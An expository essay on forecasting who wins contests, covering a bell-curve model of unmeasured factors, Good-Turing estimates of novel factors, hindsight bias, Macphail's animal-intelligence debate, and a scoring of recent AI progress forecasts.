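Suppose agent A leads agent B by *d* points on some measured score. Everything the score leaves out, such as stamina, tacit knowledge and luck, also helps one side or the other. A simple model assumes that the net effect of all this follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. A then wins unless the unmeasured factors help B by more than *d*:

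P(A wins) = Φ(*d*/*s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean.

| Spread of the unmeasured factors | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Half of A's lead | 98% |
| Equal to A's lead | 84% |
| Three times A's lead | 63% |
| Ten times A's lead | 54% |

Someone who trusts a measure of reasoning to pick winners believes that *s* is small, while someone who thinks tacit or dispersed knowledge usually decides the outcome believes it is large. Past contests can show which view is closer. If agents with a 10-point lead have won 84% of the time, *s* is about 10. If they have won only 63% of the time, *s* is about 30, and a forecaster can expect an agent to need a 30-point lead to win 84% of its contests.

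Elo's formula produces almost the same chances as a normal curve. It gives a player who is 200 points ahead a 76% chance, which matches a normal curve with a spread of about 283 points. For a 400-point lead, that curve gives 92% and Elo's formula gives 91%.

Estimating *s* takes many contests when the lead is small. If the favourite wins 63 of 100 contests, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 72%, so *s* could be anywhere from less than twice the lead to 11 times it.

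The mean may also not be zero. Suppose lower-ranked agents tend to have more practical experience, worth 5 points on average, and *s* is 10. An agent with a 10-point lead then wins 69% of the time. A forecaster who assumed a mean of zero would conclude that *s* was 20, and would give an agent with a 30-point lead a 93% chance of winning, when its real chance is over 99%. The forecaster could find the mistake by checking results at several leads.

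### Three kinds of missing factor

Some missing factors are known and measurable. Suppose *s* is 10, so the variance (*s* squared) is 100, and differences in stamina account for 64 of that. If an examiner measures stamina and finds that A and B have the same amount, the remaining variance is 36 and *s* falls to 6. If A has a 10-point lead, A's chance of winning rises from 84% to 95%.

A forecaster may know that other factors can affect the outcome without knowing how large their effect will be in a given case. For example, a chess player may sleep badly before a game, but the forecaster won't know whether this has happened. Such a factor stays in *s*. Past results include games played after bad nights, so they show roughly how much uncertainty to allow for.

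Some factors have not occurred to anyone. Before 2022, people who rated KataGo apparently did not suspect that it could overlook the capture of a ring of its own stones. A forecaster can sometimes allow for a factor without having thought of it, because a factor that has been affecting results at a steady rate has already made *s* larger. An unknown factor makes forecasts unreliable when it acts for the first time or starts to act much more often.

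Forecasters sometimes miss an ordinary factor, and people then blame the failed forecast on something inconceivable. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that radiologists would no longer be needed within five years because computers would read scans better than people. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes the two reasons he gave in June 2026 for being wrong. Demand for scans was elastic, so hospitals did more of them when they became cheaper to interpret. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who interpreted scans all day and never talked to people.

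By 2016, economists had studied elastic demand for more than a century, so Hinton's first factor was a known effect, although its size in radiology was uncertain. He could have measured the second by asking a few more radiologists how they spent their time. He was right that computers would become useful for reading scans, and he mentioned about a hundred approved systems, but he left out most of what decides whether a hospital employs a radiologist.

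### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability that a factor nobody has thought of will decide a contest, by looking at how often new factors have appeared so far. Suppose a historian studies 200 contests and identifies the deciding factor in each. Many factors recur, but 12 appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that a new factor will decide the next contest is 12/200, or 6%.

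To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 200 contests and treating it as the next one. Its deciding factor would be new if no other contest in the record shared it, which is true of 12 contests. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate the same way, as the share of a sample made up of elements that appear exactly once. This share estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything not in the sample.

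Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the Good-Turing estimate while breaking the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which security researchers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong. As testing continues, fewer inputs reveal new behaviour, and the researchers can estimate how likely the next one is to do so. They can use this probability as a measure of the remaining risk, but it covers only faults that their tests can detect.

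The 6% is the chance that a new factor will decide the next contest, whether for or against the favourite. Suppose a forecaster gives A an 84% chance of winning based on the familiar factors. A's overall chance falls to 79% if a new factor would always make A lose, and rises to 85% if it would always make A win. A forecaster who estimated *s* from the full record may not need this correction, because that record already includes the 12 surprises.

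The estimate also depends on how the historian classifies factors. "Poor morale" and "a quarrel between two officers" could be two factors that each appear once or two instances of the same one. Merging some of the rare factors into larger groups could reduce the 12 to four and the estimate to 2%. The sample is also small. For 200 contests, a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* allows up to a 14% chance that the missing mass is at least 10 percentage points above its average.

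A more serious problem arises when an opponent is looking for the gap. The mathematics assumes that observations are independent draws from the same source, and *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) relies on that independence to bound the estimate's error. An opponent looking for a weakness breaks the assumption by choosing the next contest because it differs from the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 ordinary Go games are all decided by factors that appear many times. The estimate is then zero, which may be quite accurate for the next ordinary game, but it does not apply to a game against a program trained to find something that never happened in those 1,000. Similarly, a low estimate after a million random inputs does not show that a program is safe from an attacker who has read its code.

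A forecaster who expects an opponent to look for weaknesses needs a record of past searches for them rather than of ordinary games. If ten teams have each spent a month looking for weaknesses and eight have found a new one, the next team will probably succeed too. New adversaries beat each of the repaired KataGo programs, and those defeats are better evidence about the next attack than any number of ordinary games.

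### Making room for a new possibility

When somebody discovers a new factor, Bayes' rule doesn't tell forecasters how to change their probabilities, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities they had already considered. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that forecasters should take probability for the new possibility from the old ones while keeping the ratios between the old ones the same.

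For example, suppose a forecaster gives stamina a 50% chance of deciding a contest, preparation 30% and luck 20%. She then learns of a new kind of attack and gives it a 10% chance. Under this rule, the other three fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, so stamina is still five-thirds as likely as preparation.

The rule does not determine the 10%. In a steady series of contests, the forecaster could use the Good-Turing estimate as a guide to how much probability to reserve for new factors in general, but not to how much of that belongs to this one. Keeping the ratios the same is reasonable only if the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities. If the forecaster learns that some athletes have been taking an undetected drug, she has discovered a new factor and also a reason to doubt that stamina decided the earlier contests.

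### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A forecaster may be able to predict who will win without knowing how. In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching the former world champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to tell their moves apart, so in any position his guess about the next move would be the same for either player. He can still make a testable prediction from his belief that Kasparov is better, which is that Kasparov will probably win.

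His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can confidently predict that they will end up at the airport, even though he cannot predict any of the turns. To do this, he has to know that his friend wants to take him there, and believe that his friend can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge found that he could not write a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence, and described the arrival of such minds as a point where "extrapolation breaks down". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* accepts that people usually cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. Anyone who could predict every move by the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the conclusion that nothing can be known about such an agent,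 because the agent's goal may be much easier to predict than its actions.

Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win far more often. The observer would also assume that a surprising move by Deep Blue was probably stronger than any they had seen, but that a surprising move by RandomBlue was probably bad.

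A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that coin tosses also have a predictable total and unpredictable steps. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but about half of a long series will be heads, and coins are not intelligent. The commenter is right that an unpredictable path to a predictable result is not enough to show intelligence. But the friend driving to the airport adjusts when something goes wrong, and coin tosses don't. If a road is closed, the friend takes another one and still arrives. If the first 20 of 100 tosses are heads, we should expect about 60 heads in total, because about half of the remaining 80 should be heads.

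A weaker observer should trust a stronger player only up to a point. The essay on If Anyone Builds It calls one agent instrumentally efficient relative to another if the second cannot predict any of the ways in which the first falls short of its goals. Magnus Carlsen is efficient at chess relative to most people, but not relative to Stockfish. Someone only moderately better than you will sometimes make mistakes that you correctly recognise. To be efficient relative to you, a player must be so much better that when a move looks bad to you, you doubt your own judgement. KataGo seemed to be that far ahead of amateurs in Go, but an amateur who knew about the ring attack could see a threat that KataGo missed. An agent can therefore be efficient relative to a weaker observer in most positions but not in others, and the observer may not know which are which. Arbital mentions another exception, in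 very simple and closed games. An observer who already knows the best way to play noughts and crosses has nothing to learn from a superhuman player.

Yudkowsky's conditions do not mention past results, but a forecaster who wants more than a vague expectation usually needs a record of similar contests. We believe that Kasparov can win because he has beaten many strong players, and that the friend can find the airport because people who live in a city usually can. In the model, a player's goal and ability are evidence about *d*. A forecaster also needs some idea of *s*, which includes traffic jams on the way to the airport and oversights at the chessboard. Without it, "the better planner will probably succeed" could mean a 55% or a 99% chance.

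Understanding how an agent works can partly replace a record of its past results. Before Deep Blue had played anyone, its programmers knew that it searched for winning positions. Arbital suggests that if we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that its builders were very capable without having seen them compete. Such evidence is better for showing that an agent is capable than for predicting how often it will beat a particular opponent. A record also has to come from similar contests. Kasparov's chess results are strong evidence about his next chess game but weak evidence about whether he would win an election.

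### What people think they knew

People who record what decided a past contest already know the result. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments that showed how this knowledge can distort judgement.

In the first experiment, students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, while the Gurkas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their raids. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended. He told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred, so most of these groups received false information. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

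| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate from those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to about 171%, although only one of these outcomes could happen. Fischhoff repeated the test with other events and students, making 24 comparisons in all. Students judged the reported outcome more likely in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

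Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. A historian who lists the deciding factors in 200 contests could make the same mistake in each one.

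In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome, and these guesses were 8.7 points too high.

Misremembering a favourite's chance of winning by 11 percentage points can make a contest seem much more predictable than it was. Suppose the chance was 63%, so that *s* was three times the favourite's lead. If an observer later remembers the chance as 74%, that figure implies that *s* was only about 1.6 times the lead.

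Fischhoff accepted that an outcome can be a good reason to change one's mind. If a judge has seen the Gurkas win two of four very similar wars, and they then win a fifth, the judge should raise the estimate of their chances in the next. But the students in the second experiment were still wrong to let the outcome affect their answers, because he had asked what they would have thought without knowing it.

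FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the second experiment and two failed ones. The successful attempt, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports a failed attempt with 431 participants in Brazil. The difference between hindsight and foresight was not significant, and the effect across all the comparisons was only 0.12.

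Other studies suggest that people can sometimes correct for knowing the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59%, then lowered this to 49% when asked to judge as if they did not know it. Hindsight bias can also affect one kind of judgement and not another. Participants in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

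So the size of the bias is uncertain and probably depends on the question. A forecaster can avoid relying on memory by writing down a probability, and the reasons for it, before the contest.

### When context can explain any result

Even with an honest record, people can disagree about why one agent did better. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argued that experiments had not shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. If a rat solves a problem and a goldfish does not, the goldfish may be less intelligent, or it may be less hungry, find the reward less attractive, or have trouble seeing the signals or making the required movement. Psychologists call these other factors contextual variables. Nobody can make a rat and a goldfish equally hungry, because there is no common scale for their hunger.

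Macphail supported the psychologist M. E. Bitterman's proposal to vary the conditions systematically. An experimenter might test the goldfish at many levels of hunger. If it fails at all of them while the rat succeeds at most, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference. The experimenter can then do the same for the reward, the signals and the movement. This takes a lot of work, and Macphail noted that researchers had rarely done it.

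In one of Macphail's examples, rats used to a reward of 256 food pellets slowed down sharply when it fell to 16, and then ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to four did not slow down. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish do not. But he later found that goldfish could associate one stimulus with another, the ability he had thought they lacked. Rats also did not always show the effect. It could disappear with a different reward or a different measure of their response, and it varied with age. Macphail therefore had specific, tested reasons for doubting that the first experiment showed a difference in intelligence.

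Without such reasons, Macphail's argument could explain away any result. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote his admission that there is "no finite catalogue" of the contextual variables that might matter. A critic can suggest another variable however many an experimenter rules out. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* concedes that it may therefore be impossible to disprove his hypothesis, but credits it with prompting a lot of informative research.

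The best of that research is on pigeons. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample shape and then chooses the same shape from a pair. If it has learned the general idea of matching, it should succeed with shapes it has never seen. Monkeys did this easily, but pigeons in early experiments did not. One team then varied how many times the birds had to peck the sample before the pair appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new shapes, while birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times succeeded.

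A second team required 20 pecks, but its pigeons failed. The researchers noticed that they had trained them with two shapes, while the first team had used three. A pigeon can memorise the four possible arrangements of two shapes, but three shapes have 12, which makes it easier to learn the rule. The researchers predicted that a third shape would help, and it did when they trained a new group of birds. With 20 pecks and three shapes, the pigeons did as well as monkeys on new shapes and failed in the same conditions.

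Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ in how carefully an experimenter must arrange conditions before an ability appears. Monkeys, for example, needed only one response to the sample and two training shapes. This difference between species is smaller than the difference between having an ability and lacking it, but it could decide a contest, since rivals outside a laboratory do not arrange conditions to suit each other.

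Other researchers reject Macphail's hypothesis. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that recent work on birds supports real differences in intelligence between species. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that monkeys and other primates, but not pigeons, learn to sort images faster when they can concentrate on a single feature. A defender of Macphail could reply that researchers haven't yet found the right conditions for pigeons. That possibility is a reason to do another experiment, but it isn't evidence that pigeons have the ability.

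### Explanation or excuse

The opposite mistake is to call whichever agent won superior. If we call A superior for winning on Monday and B superior for winning on Tuesday, the word adds nothing to the results. "The superior agent always wins" is then true by definition and can't help us predict Wednesday's game.

The post *The Futility of Intelligence* argues that the word "intelligence" can be uninformative. It suggests replacing the word with "magic" in sentences about what a highly intelligent AI would do, and checking whether they become any less informative. One reply compares intelligence to speed. "The cheetah won because it was fast" rules out other explanations, such as a head start. "The general won because he was intelligent" likewise rules out a larger army, better weapons and luck.

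Another commenter answered that speed and numbers are easier to measure separately from the result. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and calls himself a genius. One in 16 generals of ordinary ability would do the same by luck. If half of all generals were geniuses who never lost, the chance that he was one of them would be about 94%. If only one in 100 were such geniuses, the chance would be about 14%. To find out more, we could ask other generals what they thought of his tactics before each battle, test him in war games, or wait for the fifth battle.

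When the favourite loses, a factor offered as the explanation must pass the same test of predicting new cases, or it is only an excuse. Some factor will fit almost any set of past results. If an analyst checks 1,024 irrelevant yes-or-no facts against the results of ten contests, on average one of them will match all ten by chance. That fact would have only one chance in 32 of also matching the next five. In the model, a genuine factor also makes *s* smaller in contests that nobody used to find it.

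The number of training shapes passes this test because researchers used it to predict the success of a new group of pigeons. KataGo's weakness also passes, because a human could use it to beat programs that the original adversary had never trained against. So do the general scales of task demands, which researchers used to predict which new questions a language model would answer. Tacit knowledge fails if it is only a name for whatever made the favourite lose, but it passes if someone measures it in advance, for example by recording which laser builders have visited a working laboratory, and then predicts who will succeed.

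Hinton's first explanation could also be tested. If elastic demand protected radiologists, it should protect other workers whose services people would buy much more of at a lower price, but not workers whose services people already have enough of. Several of METR's explanations for why AI slowed programmers down in 2025 have not yet been tested this way.

A one-off event can explain an outcome without changing how we rank the agents involved. If a meteorite hits a general's headquarters, the strike explains why he lost the battle, but it gives us little reason to expect him to lose the next one.

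### Scoring forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI progress are a good test of foresight because many people wrote down numbers and dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In the table, FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
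|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important problems solved by October |

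Both of Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated range, and the other two were much too slow. In the model's terms, the errors did not have a mean of zero. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI researchers did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have worked well to predict that whatever those leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

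Todd blames two mistakes for forecasting progress that was too slow. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. A score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% in a similar time, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, which is some evidence that they were the cause.

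Both mistakes involved factors that people had already thought of. In March 2025, Todd named four sources of progress, including larger training runs and letting models think for longer. All four kept working, but he underestimated how much they would contribute. Hinton's forecast likewise underestimated elastic demand. These cases suggest that a surprising result is poor evidence that its causes were unknowable.

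The superforecasters' results show why a record has to come from similar contests. Their success in geopolitics was good evidence of general forecasting skill, but people with less impressive records who knew more about AI did better on these questions. Ranking the groups on this evidence alone would still be risky, because the forecasts all depended on the same underlying trend and so are closer to one test than to dozens. Anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have looked wise in this period, as the general did after four lucky wins. Forecasts made during a slowdown would help to show whether the more accurate group knew more or was just more optimistic.

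Most forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and many others expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he finds that there were none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but he finds it puzzling that such capable systems have not yet changed daily life more. To predict the economic effects, even a forecaster who knew every test score in advance would have needed to know how quickly firms would change the way they work.
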